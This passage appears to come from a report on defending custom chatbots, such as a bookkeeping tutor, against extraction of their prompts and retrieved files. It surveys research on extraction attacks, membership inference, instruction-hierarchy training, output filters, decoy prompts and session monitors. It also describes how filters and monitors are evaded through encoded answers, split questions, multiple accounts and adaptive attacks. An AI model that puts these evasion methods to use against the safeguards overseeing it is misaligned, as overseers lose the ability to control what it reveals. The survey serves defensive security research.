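All the attacks described so far include an instruction to copy, which a filter can look for and a model can learn to refuse. *Silent Leaks* (Wang et al., 2025) describes an attack without that instruction, called IKEA (implicit knowledge extraction attack). The attacker's program lists topics that the chatbot probably covers and asks an ordinary question about one of them. If the answer is useful, the program becomes more likely to choose that topic and others close to it. If the chatbot declines or has nothing to add, the program becomes less likely to choose that topic again. It continues until the answers repeat themselves or the chatbot blocks it.

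With the tutor, such a conversation would look like a diligent learner working through the syllabus. The attacker has to piece the content together from explanations in the tutor's own words, which is a poor way to steal the course book. The same method would work much better on the price sheet, where a paraphrase is enough.

### Six attacks against four defences

These papers used different stores, models and measures, so their rates are hard to compare. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026) therefore ran six attacks under the same conditions in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. The four collections they used were the medical conversations, the Enron e-mails, questions and answers about Harry Potter, and a small encyclopedia of Pokémon. The answers came from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models. The table shows how many different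 passages each attack found per 100 passages retrieved, averaged over the four collections. The last column shows the result when the search returned only passages above a minimum similarity to the question.

| Attack | How it chooses what to send | No defence | Minimum similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandText | Random sentences from a language model | 11.7 | 6.0 |
| RandToken | Random word-pieces | 20.3 | 11.2 |
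| RandEmb | Text built to resemble random Wikipedia sentences | 56.9 | 28.7 |
| DGEA | Text built to be far from what it has found | 60.9 | 24.0 |
| RAG-Thief | Continuations of what it has found, and new subjects | 26.5 | 22.4 |
| IKEA | Ordinary questions on likely topics | 24.5 | 31.3 |

Without a defence, RandEmb, a fairly crude random method, found twice as many different passages as RAG-Thief or IKEA. The researchers attribute this to repetition, because RAG-Thief's continuations overlap and different topics can still lead to similar questions. When they made each attack avoid its own earlier questions and the passages it had already found, all six attacks improved. IKEA's score rose from 24.5 to 35.5, and RandEmb's from 56.9 to 71.8.

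DGEA leads only if the attacker uses the same embedding model as the chatbot. With a different model, its results fell sharply, while RAG-Thief and IKEA did about as well as before. A learner usually can't know which embedding model the tutor uses. SNAPRAG reports high rates without that knowledge, perhaps because it starts from real passages and makes only small changes, so its questions stay close to the subject.

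Requiring a minimum similarity also works mainly against attacks that send unnatural text. Questions from RAG-Thief and IKEA typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.4 to the passages they retrieved, while RandEmb and DGEA scored about 0.2. A minimum of 0.3 removed many of the passages that RandEmb and DGEA retrieved but left most of those that RAG-Thief and IKEA retrieved. Raising it to 0.5 or more stopped nearly every attack, but the search then missed many passages that honest users needed. The benchmark doesn't explain why IKEA's figure rose under this defence. The minimum may have removed passages that kept recurring, which would raise the share of distinct passages without giving the attacker anything new.

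A second defence had a language model read each message and reject any that asked for copied text. This blocked most messages from the other five attacks but did little against IKEA, whose messages contain no such request. The third defence, a refusal instruction in the system prompt, reduced copying in most cases, but IKEA still succeeded comparatively often. Qi, Zhang and colleagues had found an even weaker effect on Llama 3 8B, where telling the model not to repeat the retrieved text cut the share they could reconstruct from 88.9 to 87.6 per cent. Changing how the model handles the order of its input cut the share to 58.0 per cent, and combining the two cut it to 52.3 per cent.

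The fourth defence, telling the model to summarise the passages and include only what the question required, reduced copying in every attack. In an additional test on Vietnamese medical questions, the word overlap between RandToken's answers and the retrieved text fell from 100 to 4 out of 100. But Zeng and colleagues found that summarising the passages first roughly halved leakage from random messages and had little effect on messages aimed at particular information. In the e-mails, slightly more personal data leaked than without summarising. Lyu and colleagues found that summaries did little to stop ALDEN. A summary leaves out what the question doesn't ask about, so it protects the wording of a passage better than it protects a fact the attacker has asked for.

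IKEA's word overlap scores were close to zero in the Chinese and Vietnamese tests, with or without a defence, but they understate what the attack obtains. IKEA's answers blend several passages, so the benchmark compared each answer with all the retrieved passages joined into one text. A short answer will score low on that comparison even if every fact in it is right.

Qi, Sahu and colleagues also tried rewriting the store before anyone asks a question, so that the search never retrieves the original wording. This worked better than both summaries and refusal instructions, although the answers still scored an average of 53 out of 100 for similarity in meaning to the passages. Rewriting would have cost an estimated $6,097 for the Enron e-mails but cost only $1.60 for the 1,300 Pokémon entries, so the training company could afford to rewrite its 400 passages. That might keep the exact text of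 the course book from leaking, but it wouldn't protect the prices, which the rewritten price sheet must still contain to answer questions about them.

The benchmark paper concludes that no single defence is enough, and the findings of the other 2026 papers agree. ALDEN kept working when the chatbot reworded each question before searching or changed the order of the retrieved passages. Adding random noise to the embeddings reduced the leaks, but enough noise to reduce them noticeably also made the search worse. Coşğun and colleagues tested SNAPRAG on five chatbots that checked both questions and answers, and report recovering between 50.7 and 96.3 per cent of the stores.

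### Asking only whether a document is there

In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a document, or knows roughly what it says, and wants to find out only whether the store contains it. One method is to ask questions that the chatbot could answer correctly only by consulting the document. Naseh and colleagues proposed a version for RAG systems in 2025 that uses questions in ordinary language, so a filter for requests to copy text would have little to detect.

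Suppose an attacker has a copy of a case report and writes ten yes-or-no questions about small details in it. If the report is in the store, assume that the chatbot gets all ten right. If not, and it guesses, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. Ten correct answers therefore multiply the odds that the report is in the store by 1,024:

odds afterwards = odds before × 1,024

An attacker who began with even odds is now almost certain, but one who picked the report almost blindly, at odds of 1 to 1,000, has reached only about even odds. The attack is therefore most dangerous when the attacker already has good reason to suspect that the document is there. The attacker can also be misled if the chatbot can answer from general knowledge or a similar document, so the details have to be unusual.

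If a clinic's chatbot draws only on the records of patients treated for HIV, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record is in the store also learns that the neighbour has HIV, even if the chatbot never quotes the record. In a law firm's store, the presence of a draft complaint can show that an employee has consulted lawyers about their employer, or that a company is preparing for a dispute it has not announced. The feedback file in the bookkeeping tutor is less sensitive, but an employer could use it to check whether someone had taken the course.

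Limits on copying do little to stop an attacker from inferring whether a document is in the store, because the attacker needs only a few short answers. Refusals can also reveal that the document is there. If the chatbot says it has no information about most names but declines to discuss one, the difference suggests that the store contains something about that person. To prevent this kind of membership inference, the answers would have to be nearly the same whether or not the document was in the store, which differential privacy is designed to ensure.

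## How far does training on an instruction hierarchy protect secrets?

Many of the attacks described so far work because the model gives a learner's request about as much weight as the builder's refusal instruction. Developers try to correct this by training models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of text so that the model follows the higher-ranked source when two conflict. This training has made direct requests for a secret much less successful, but it offers less protection when the chatbot has to use the secret in its answers.

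### Ranks and training examples

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method at OpenAI. It compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full control of the machine. It ranked the system prompt first, the user's message second, the model's own earlier output third, and results from tools such as web search last.

The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that is aligned with the higher-ranked ones. It should ignore a misaligned one, or refuse if ignoring it leaves nothing useful to do. To teach this, the researchers had language models write many artificial conversations of several kinds.

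| Lower-ranked text | Example | Answer the model learns to give |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned request | The system prompt asks for a poem, and the user wants it in Spanish with 20 lines | The answer it would give if the system prompt had asked for all of it |
| Misaligned request | The user tries to make the chatbot break one of its rules | The answer it would give without having seen the request, or a refusal |
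| Instruction in a web page | A search result tells the model to add a link | The answer it would give without that instruction |
| Request for the system prompt | The user asks for a full copy of the instructions | A refusal |
| Basic question about the system prompt | The user asks whether the chatbot can search the web | A normal answer |

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version trained without them. Resistance to system prompt extraction improved by 63 per cent, the largest gain in their main tests. Training on the examples also improved password protection, although the researchers had deliberately left out password attacks. Describing the ranking in the system prompt, which any builder can do, worked much less well than training.

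The extraction test counted an answer as a leak only if it contained more than half the words of the system prompt, so revealing only the tutor's discount sentence would not have counted.

On most tests, the trained model answered harmless messages almost as readily as the other version. It did worse on two, one made up of harmless questions about the system prompt and the other of harmless requests worded like attacks. Wallace and colleagues made both tests difficult on purpose and expected little effect in ordinary use. But users of a custom chatbot have good reason to ask what it can do and what it relies on, and those questions resemble the ones in the first test. GPT-3.5 Turbo is long obsolete, and OpenAI has since developed training that penalises needless refusals.

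### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell models and builders

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the first version, published in 2024, it already gave the developer's message precedence over the user's, as OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* explains. The October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), has a longer ranking, called the chain of command:

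1. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation
2. System rules and messages from OpenAI
3. Developer messages
4. User messages
5. Guidelines, which are defaults that can give way to context
6. Text with no authority, such as tool results and quoted passages

OpenAI counts the builder of a custom GPT as a developer, so the tutor's system prompt outranks the learner's messages. If a search tool returns a comment from the feedback file, any instructions in that comment have no authority.

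The root rules include a section on confidentiality. By default, the model should keep the wording of the system prompt private, even if the builder writes no refusal instruction, and it should apply the same caution to private content in files. It should also withhold paraphrases and outlines "that could enable reconstruction" of the private text. It may usually reveal basic facts, such as which tools it has. OpenAI encourages developers to mark which parts of their messages are private and which the model may share.

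OpenAI compares the model to a customer service agent who uses a training manual to answer customers but doesn't show it to them. In one example, a shop's chatbot has instructions to give no refunds and to sound sympathetic when it declines them. The developer allows it to share the first instruction but not the second. The chatbot should refuse to hand over its instructions, but it should tell customers who ask that it can't give refunds.

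The model should also avoid confirming or denying that a confidential instruction exists. When a user asks whether its instructions contain a certain word, it should decline to answer instead of lying. OpenAI permits a lie only as a last resort, when nothing else would protect information explicitly marked as confidential or when the user is clearly acting in bad faith. Some of the 2024 training examples had taught the model to make false denials. In one, it told the user that the chat contained no earlier message, although there was a system prompt.

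OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. Its *Model Release Notes* mention no change to the confidentiality rules in either update, though both included small edits that the notes do not list.

These rules are a target, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its released models do not yet fully follow them. One reason is that training cannot cover every situation. Another is that a model can give the right answers during training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation.

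Anthropic's *Reduce prompt leak* warns builders that no method is foolproof. It recommends trying to leak-proof a prompt only when absolutely necessary, because the added complexity can make the model worse at the rest of its job. It suggests first checking the model's finished answers for leaks.

In one technique from the guidance, the builder writes the opening words of the model's answer as a reminder of the key instructions. This makes use of the fact that refusals depend on their first few words. However, according to a Chinese version of the guidance, several newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, no longer allow builders to do this.

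### Marking text by its source

Ranking instructions by source helps only if the model can identify the source of each piece of text. Chat systems put special markers around messages, but such markers did not stop GPT-4 from repeating its system prompt in 2023. Researchers have therefore tried to give the model a stronger signal of where text comes from.

StruQ, a method from 2024, separates instructions from data. According to Wallace and colleagues, it trains a model to ignore every instruction in the user's input, so that only the system prompt can give orders. Tong Wu and colleagues proposed another approach in the same year, called instructional segment embedding. As Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe it, this method learns a list of numbers for each source and adds it to the embedding of every word-piece from that source:

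input = embedding(word-piece) + embedding(source)

The word "reveal" then enters the model as different numbers depending on whether the builder or the learner wrote it. A third method, FocalLoRA (2025), adjusts only the parts of the model that respond to conflicts between instructions.

Marking the source is most useful against indirect prompt injection. The tutor never needs to obey a comment in the feedback file, so training the model to ignore every instruction from that source doesn't make it less useful. Marking the source works equally well for a chatbot with one fixed job, such as translating whatever text it receives.

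The tutor has to follow nearly all of a learner's messages, so knowing that a request came from a learner doesn't help the model decide whether to refuse it. Similarly, the model can tell from a retrieved passage's label that it shouldn't follow instructions in the passage, but not how much of the passage the learner may see.

Security engineers treat preventing unauthorised changes and keeping secrets as separate problems. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares the instruction hierarchy to a "no write up" rule, which stops a less trusted source from changing something more trusted. An instruction hierarchy doesn't provide the classic secrecy rule, "no read up", which stops people from reading material above their clearance. A custom chatbot can undermine that rule by design, because the model reads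 the tutors' guide on behalf of a learner who isn't allowed to read it.

### The results of newer training

Guo and colleagues at OpenAI designed IH-Challenge to avoid three problems with earlier training. A model may fail a test because the task is too hard, even if it ranked the instructions correctly. Judges may disagree about whether an answer broke a rule. A model can also score well on secrecy by refusing every message that mentions a password.

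They therefore chose simple tasks that a short program could grade, such as keeping a PIN secret, avoiding certain words or answering in a fixed format. During training, a second model without safety guardrails wrote a conflicting message, tried it on the model being trained, and used the result to revise the message. Some tasks stated that the password was not confidential, and refusing in those tasks counted as a failure.

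The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini this way and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. Across 16 tests, the average share of correct responses rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. The table shows tests relevant to custom chatbots. Where a test had more than one version, the table uses the one with the rule in the developer's message.

| Test | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords from the Gandalf game | 98% | 100% |
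| Attacks from the Tensor Trust game | 76% | 91% |
| Mathematics tutor with a secret answer | 97% | 99% |
| Developer–user conflicts in longer conversations | 83% | 95% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten cases | 82% | 89% |
| Injected instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 44% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust cases with no conflict, where the model should comply | 91% | 90% |

The RealGuardrails cases come from *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), by researchers outside the project, though OpenAI ran the test itself.

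The mathematics test is closest to the bookkeeping tutor's job. The system prompt contains the answer to a problem, the user tries to get it, and the model may give hints. A score of 99 per cent suggests that a model can help a learner while withholding one final answer. The tutors' guide is harder to protect, because its model answers have many steps and each useful hint may give away one of them.

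Training made the model somewhat worse at ordinary conversation. GPT-5-Mini won 71 per cent of comparisons with OpenAI's older model o1, while the trained version, GPT-5-Mini-R, won 66 per cent. A score meant to reflect users' style preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

Training reduced helpfulness much more when the researchers left out the tasks that penalised needless refusals. Average resistance to attack then rose slightly, from 94.1 to 95.7 per cent, but the score for answering harmless requests fell from 95.0 to 83.1 per cent. Helpfulness in a separate set of safety tests fell from 77.3 to 61.3 per cent. A builder comparing models should therefore be wary of any secrecy score reported without a score for needless refusals.

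Guo and colleagues also tested reminders, such as repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the user's message. These helped the original GPT-5-Mini but slightly weakened its other abilities. GPT-5-Mini-R had less room to improve, and such measures weakened its other abilities more. Some also made it less resistant to attack.

All these results come from OpenAI's tests of its own small experimental model. Released models have improved less steadily. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues found that several successors to GPT-5 leaked a code that GPT-5 had kept secret. A builder therefore can't assume that a chatbot will keep secrets better after the platform moves it to a newer model.

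### Requests that conflict with nothing

Guo and colleagues define the hierarchy in terms of the answers that each source would accept. The model starts with every possible answer and goes down the ranks, keeping only the answers that the next source also accepts:

allowed_i = allowed_(i−1) ∩ accepted_i, if at least one answer is left

allowed_i = allowed_(i−1), otherwise

The second line means that the model ignores a source whose demands it cannot meet without breaking a higher-ranked instruction.

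Suppose the tutor can only print the model answer, point out a wrong line, explain the method or refuse. The builder's instruction not to reveal files rules out printing the answer. If a learner demands the model answer, no response satisfies both the builder and the learner, so the tutor ignores the demand and chooses one of the other three responses. But if the learner asks which line of an exercise is wrong, pointing it out is acceptable to both, so there is no conflict and the tutor does it.

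A tutor can follow its instructions in every answer and still reveal the whole solution over several answers. An exercise with ten lines, each of which belongs in one of four accounts, has 4^10, or 1,048,576, possible solutions. If the tutor says only whether the entire exercise is right, a learner who guesses may need an enormous number of attempts. If it says which lines are wrong, the learner can keep the right ones, try a new account for each of the others, and have the correct solution by the fourth attempt.

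This may be acceptable for model answers, since the tutor's job is to lead learners to the solution. It is more damaging for the price sheet. If the tutor may quote prices, a competitor can ask what the course costs for 20, 50 and 100 employees and work out the discounts. Even the old system prompt's offer of 30 per cent off to customers who threaten to leave could have come out without an attack, because the tutor would have obeyed its builder by making the offer to anyone who threatened to leave.

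OpenAI's confidentiality rule partly answers this objection. It forbids disclosures that would let someone reconstruct private text, so a series of small questions can conflict with it even when each question is harmless. But the model has to detect what the answers would reveal together, and it can't do that if a user asks each question in a new chat.

The builder could instead write a stricter rule, for example that the tutor must not use the price sheet when answering learners. This creates a conflict that the hierarchy can settle, but it removes the reason for giving the tutor the sheet.

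Training examples also concentrate on choosing between commands. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that pairs two instructions for processing the same text, such as one asking for capital letters and another for lower case. A program carries out each instruction, and the model learns to prefer the result that the higher-ranked source wanted. This easily produces clear examples of obedience, but there is no such pair of results when a tutoring chatbot has to decide how much of a model answer to include in an explanation.

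### An average and the message that gets through

A test score is an average over the messages that the testers chose, while an attacker needs only one message that works. If leak(a) is the probability that message a extracts the secret, and T is the set of n test messages, then:

(1/n) Σ leak(a) ≤ highest leak(a) in T ≤ highest leak(a) among all possible messages

The test measures the share of messages that fail to extract the secret, but a builder with a valuable secret cares about whether any message can extract it. If 990 of 1,000 test messages never work and ten always do, the model scores 99 per cent, yet anyone who finds one of those ten can get the secret every time and tell others how.

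Guo and colleagues looked for such messages by paying 127 people to attack the models. Each person received several assignments, each pairing a model with one of the 19 kinds of task in IH-Challenge. The attackers could revise their messages after seeing the model's answers. For most assignments, those who succeeded shared a $510 bonus, which discouraged them from passing on their methods.

The attackers succeeded in 36.2 per cent of their assignments against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7 per cent against the trained model, GPT-5-Mini-R, even though they made more attempts per assignment against the trained model (an average of 52, compared with 33). This is a substantial improvement, measured by a more realistic test than a fixed list of messages. But only some of the 19 kinds of task involved secrets, so 11.7 per cent is not a leak rate for confidential text.

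The 11.7 per cent is also the success rate of one person, whereas a public chatbot has many users. The 265 assignments against GPT-5-Mini-R average about 14 people for each kind of task. If each of them had an independent 11.7 per cent chance, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 82 per cent.

Some tasks were probably much easier to break than others, so the attack success rate on the rest would be lower than the overall figure. The roughly 31 successful attacks could even have all come from three kinds of task. A builder would need the results for each task to know whether protecting secrets was one of the weak ones.

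Guo and colleagues also trained a model to attack GPT-5-Mini-R, which they kept unchanged. The attacker, a version of GPT-5 without its safety guardrails, received a reward whenever it made GPT-5-Mini-R break a rule. Its success rate started low but rose steadily during training. People attacking a custom chatbot can improve in the same way as long as the platform keeps using the same model.

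## Can filters, decoys and monitoring stop what the model lets through?

Besides relying on the model itself, a platform can check a learner's message before the model reads it, check the answer before the learner sees it, replace the secret text with a disguised version, or watch for suspicious patterns over many messages. These defences stop many attacks, but each misses some, and tests against known attacks often make them look stronger than they are. A company that runs its own chatbot on a provider's model can add these defences, but the builder of a custom GPT cannot add most of them because OpenAI controls what happens between the user and the model.

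### Checking the question

A question classifier is usually a small language model that estimates how likely a message is to be an attack. It learns from examples, so it works best on attacks that resemble them. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested two public classifiers, PromptGuard and LLM Guard. PromptGuard caught about 96 per cent of attacks that paraphrased well-known requests for the prompt. It caught 57 per cent of the messages from PLeak, the search program described earlier, and 35 per cent of those from LeakAgent, an AI agent that learns to extract private text. LLM Guard caught 78 per cent of the PLeak messages and 72 per cent of the LeakAgent messages.

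The attacks that a filter misses may be enough for an attacker. In *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) started with 193 known attack messages and kept only those that the PromptGuard filter classified as harmless. They still extracted nearly every system prompt from two Llama models with the remaining messages.

A platform can also reword suspicious messages instead of blocking them. *PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) used GPT-3.5, which is now obsolete, to do this. In one case, it removed a command to ignore the earlier instructions but left in the request to spell-check them. On a small Llama model, rewording reduced the average similarity between the extracted and original prompts only from 91.0 to 89.3 out of 100. The same attacks scored 73.2 when the chatbot had no system prompt, so 73.2 is roughly the score when an attacker learns nothing. Rewording made no difference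 to inversion attacks.

*Proxy Barrier* uses a different test. A second model is told only to repeat the user's message, and if it does anything else, the message probably contains a command strong enough to override instructions. *Proxy Barrier* claims to be up to 98.8 per cent effective. But a plain question about discounts contains no such command, so the second model would probably repeat it correctly and the question would get through.

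### Comparing the answer with the secret

An output filter checks the answer, so it can catch a leak however the user phrased the request. A common version blocks any answer that shares a run of five word-pieces with the system prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tried this in 2023 and found it insufficient. If each word is one piece, changing the fifth and tenth words of a ten-word sentence leaves no run of five to match. A translation or a Base64 copy usually leaves no matching text at all. The filter also misses very short secrets, such as "30 per cent".

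Larger models seem to make the problem worse because they more reliably follow instructions to disguise their answers. With the filter on, Zhuang and colleagues extracted between 13 and 50 per cent of the prompts from a model with 3.8 billion parameters, depending on the task, and between 70 and 100 per cent from one with 70 billion.

The filter also blocked good answers. When the system prompt contained worked examples in mathematics, the 70-billion-parameter model's score on new problems fell to 38 per cent of its usual level, and a smaller model's fell to 5 per cent, presumably because correct solutions used the same phrases as the examples. The bookkeeping tutor would have this problem too, since its explanations should resemble the tutors' guide and it is supposed to quote the course book. The training company could exempt the course book from the filter, but then the filter would not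 protect the book.

Comparing embeddings instead of words catches some paraphrases. But Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model trained mainly on English text, so an attacker could get an English prompt past their filter by asking for a French translation of it.

A marker string, or canary, avoids most false alarms. The builder puts a random string of, say, 16 letters and digits into the secret text, and a program looks for it in every answer. There are about 5 × 10^28 such strings, so an answer that contains the right one almost certainly copied it. But the program misses summaries, encoded copies and extracts that leave out the marker. A marker at the top of a file also won't appear in most of the passages cut from that file, so the company would need one in each of its 400 passages. Markers catch a leak as it happens, while watermarks help to prove copying afterwards.

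### Judging what the answer means

A second language model can judge whether an answer reveals the secret, even if the answer paraphrases or translates it. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove a limit on what such a judge can detect. Suppose a user has told the tutor to write "ledger" in place of "30 per cent". The answer "ledger" then reveals the discount to the user but looks harmless to a judge that sees only the answer.

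The proof extends this to every possible answer. If a text is forbidden, an encoded copy must be forbidden too when the user can decode it. For any harmless text, there is some code that turns a forbidden text into it. A judge that doesn't know the code therefore has only two consistent choices for the set P of permitted answers, where Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n:

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

It must forbid everything or permit everything.

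This result assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the models of 2023 often made mistakes, although a code sandbox could do the encoding for them. The result also assumes that the judge is given only the answer. A judge given the whole conversation may detect the user setting up the code, and the theorem does not cover that case. Even then, if the user describes the code as a program, the judge may have to run it to determine what it does. The theorem also does not measure how often attacks succeed in practice, so a filter that fails in theory may still stop most of them. It does not rule out a list of pre-approved answers either, but a tutor restricted to such a list could do little more than an FAQ page.

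A user can also collect a secret in permitted pieces, using a separate conversation for each. Glukhov and colleagues point out that two permitted answers, such as "yes" and "no", are enough. If the tutor's discount is a whole number from 0 to 100, seven yes-or-no questions can identify it, because seven answers can distinguish 2^7, or 128, values. The course book has 72,000 words, or about 3.5 million binary digits at six characters a word and eight digits a character, so copying it this way would take about 3.5 million questions. The method therefore mainly threatens short facts. It also requires the attacker to know what to ask and the model to answer correctly.

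Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, tested a less extreme version. Their program split multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry into harmless-looking parts, put these to a larger model, and combined the answers. A filter called Llama Guard checked both the questions and the answers. The researchers measured how much the attacker learned from the probability it gave to the correct choice before and after:

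leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

If a competitor's confidence that the discount is 30 per cent rises from 10 to 90 per cent, the leakage is about 1.98, using natural logarithms. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 per cent is also ninefold, but the leakage is only 0.02 because the competitor still has little idea of the answer.

Splitting the questions leaked more than a standard jailbreak in all four comparisons, though one of the differences could easily be due to chance. It also raised fewer alarms, averaging 0.03 to 0.34 per attack, compared with 0.13 to 2.07 for the jailbreak. Each attack typically took six exchanges. The leaked information came from the model's training rather than private files, but in both cases a filter that judges answers one at a time can miss a leak spread across several answers.

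In principle, a platform could limit the total leakage. If each answer leaks at most ε and the answers reveal nothing extra in combination, k answers leak at most k × ε. The 2024 paper proposes enforcing the limit by replacing randomly chosen answers with blanks. Suppose the worst possible answer leaks 2 units and the platform accepts a total leak of 2 units over 100 questions. Each answer may then leak 0.02 units on average, so the platform can send only one real answer in 100. That would make the tutor useless, and the calculation still works only if someone can specify in advance what information is forbidden and how much the worst answer would reveal.

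### Disguising the prompt

Another approach changes the secret text itself, so that an attacker who extracts it gets nothing useful. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (2024) describes replacing the system prompt with a disguised version that produces much the same behaviour. It reports that attackers in realistic conditions could not recover anything meaningful.

ProxyPrompt adds a decoy. Someone who controls a model can give it embeddings directly instead of words, including embeddings that correspond to no readable text. Zhuang and colleagues' program starts with random ones and adjusts them to minimise the sum of two differences:

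loss = difference from the original prompt's answers + difference from the decoy when asked for the prompt

The first term, which the program estimates from about 100 typical questions, keeps the chatbot useful. The second term pushes any extracted text towards a fixed sentence unrelated to the real prompt.

Zhuang and colleagues tested 264 combinations of model and prompt. ProxyPrompt protected 250 of them (94.7 per cent), while the five-piece output filter protected 113. The 14 leaks under ProxyPrompt revealed the general purpose of a prompt but not its detailed instructions. The chatbots kept at least 93 per cent of their usual performance on every task. Without the decoy term, ProxyPrompt protected 214 combinations.

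Disguising the prompt requires access to the inside of the model, so builders can use this method on a closed model only if the provider offers it as a service. It also needs a fixed prompt, so it doesn't suit retrieved passages, which change with every question. It probably offers little protection against inversion, because the disguised prompt has to produce the same behaviour as the original.

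### What to send instead of a leak

When a filter detects a leak and the chatbot refuses to answer, the refusal itself can give away the secret. Jiang and colleagues showed this with an e-mail drafting chatbot whose hidden prompt set a limit of 100 words. An attacker could ask it to repeat a sentence containing a guess at the limit. The chatbot repeated wrong guesses but gave no reply when the guess was close to 100. A competitor could find the tutor's discount the same way.

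PromptKeeper sends a substitute answer instead, which the model writes using a dummy prompt of similar length and no secrets. To decide when to do this, it calculates the average log probability of the original answer r, given the secret prompt p and the question q:

M = (1/n) Σ log P(r_i | p, q, r_1 … r_(i−1))

PromptKeeper compares M with values recorded in advance for answers written with and without the secret prompt. It replaces any answer that seems to depend on the prompt. The test does not look for shared words, so translating the prompt does not automatically defeat it.

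On the small Llama model, PromptKeeper cut the similarity score of direct attacks from 91.0 to 73.1, about the same as with no system prompt. The score for inversion attacks fell from 90.9 to 85.0, slightly above the 83.0 they scored with no system prompt.

PromptKeeper sometimes gives a learner a general chatbot's answer instead of the tutor's, and stricter settings make this more common. It also needs word probabilities, which providers of closed models often withhold, and new reference values whenever the prompt changes, which can happen with every question in retrieval-augmented generation.

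### Why most alarms may be false

Even an accurate filter can produce mostly false alarms if leaks are rare. Suppose a chatbot gives 100,000 answers a day and 100 of them leak. A filter catches 95 per cent of the leaks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other answers:

true alarms = 0.95 × 100 = 95

false alarms = 0.01 × 99,900 = 999

share of alarms that are real = 95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

If the platform blocks the flagged answers, 999 harmless answers a day never reach users, which may be tolerable. If it suspends accounts after a single alarm, most of the people it punishes will be honest. Reviewing a day's alarms at one minute each would take a person about 18 hours.

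Test results can hide this problem because researchers include so many attacks. In Nayan and colleagues' tests, one message in ten was an attack. At that rate, if a monitor caught every attack and flagged 3.4 per cent of ordinary messages, about 77 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If only one message in 1,000 were an attack, about 3 per cent of its alarms would be correct.

A second filter with the same error rates can reduce false alarms. If the platform acts only when both filters raise an alarm, and their mistakes are independent, it catches about 90 leaks and acts on only ten false alarms. About 90 per cent of the alarms it acts on are real, but ten leaks get through instead of five. Filters trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so the real improvement would probably be smaller.

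### Limits on the number and pattern of questions

Collecting all 400 of the tutor's passages takes at least 80 questions, so a limit of 20 questions a day would spread the attack over at least four days. With four accounts, the same person could finish in one day. Limits protect a large collection much better than they protect the price sheet, which a competitor could extract in as few as four questions.

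A platform can also look for patterns across messages. Nayan and colleagues' monitor, AdvGuard, computes an embedding for each message and links the message to the most similar earlier one if the two are close enough. When someone keeps rewording the same request, the links form a growing cluster. A statistical test picks out unusually strong clusters, and a small neural network examines how the links are arranged to distinguish an attacker from someone revising an essay. If the network detects an attack, the platform blocks the rest of the session.

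In tests that hid attacks among real conversations, AdvGuard's message classifier caught 69 per cent of attack messages on its own. Adding the test for clusters raised this to 100 per cent. The complete monitor wrongly flagged 1.3 to 3.4 per cent of ordinary messages.

Nayan and colleagues also ran PLeak and LeakAgent against several defences on four small open models. The table gives the range of success rates. An attack counted as successful if the recovered text contained the whole system prompt.

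| Defence | PLeak | LeakAgent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74–97% | 85–98% |
| Protective instructions before and after the user's message | 48–91% | 37–95% |
| Output filter | 9–29% | 9–33% |
| Prompt Obfuscation | 1–2% | 1–14% |
| PromptKeeper | 0–1% | 0–3% |
| AdvGuard | 1–2% | 1–9% |

These results are encouraging, but the measure ignores partial leaks. AdvGuard also needs about 30 related messages before it can analyse a cluster, and relies on its message classifier until then. Nayan and colleagues exclude attackers who use several accounts or sessions that the platform can't connect.

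The monitor may also be less suited to protecting files. Programs such as ALDEN choose questions unlike their earlier ones, so their questions would not form a cluster. A learner who keeps asking about the same difficult exercise could form a cluster by accident.

### Attacks designed around the defence

PLeak and LeakAgent can adjust their messages after a failure, but their developers did not design them to beat AdvGuard. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on 12 published defences. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated searches, models trained to attack, and a competition with more than 500 people.

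| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an automatically optimised protective prompt | 96–98% |
| Circuit Breakers, StruQ | Train the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
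| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading the input | Bypassed every time |
| MELON | Runs the task twice, the second time with a different request, and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

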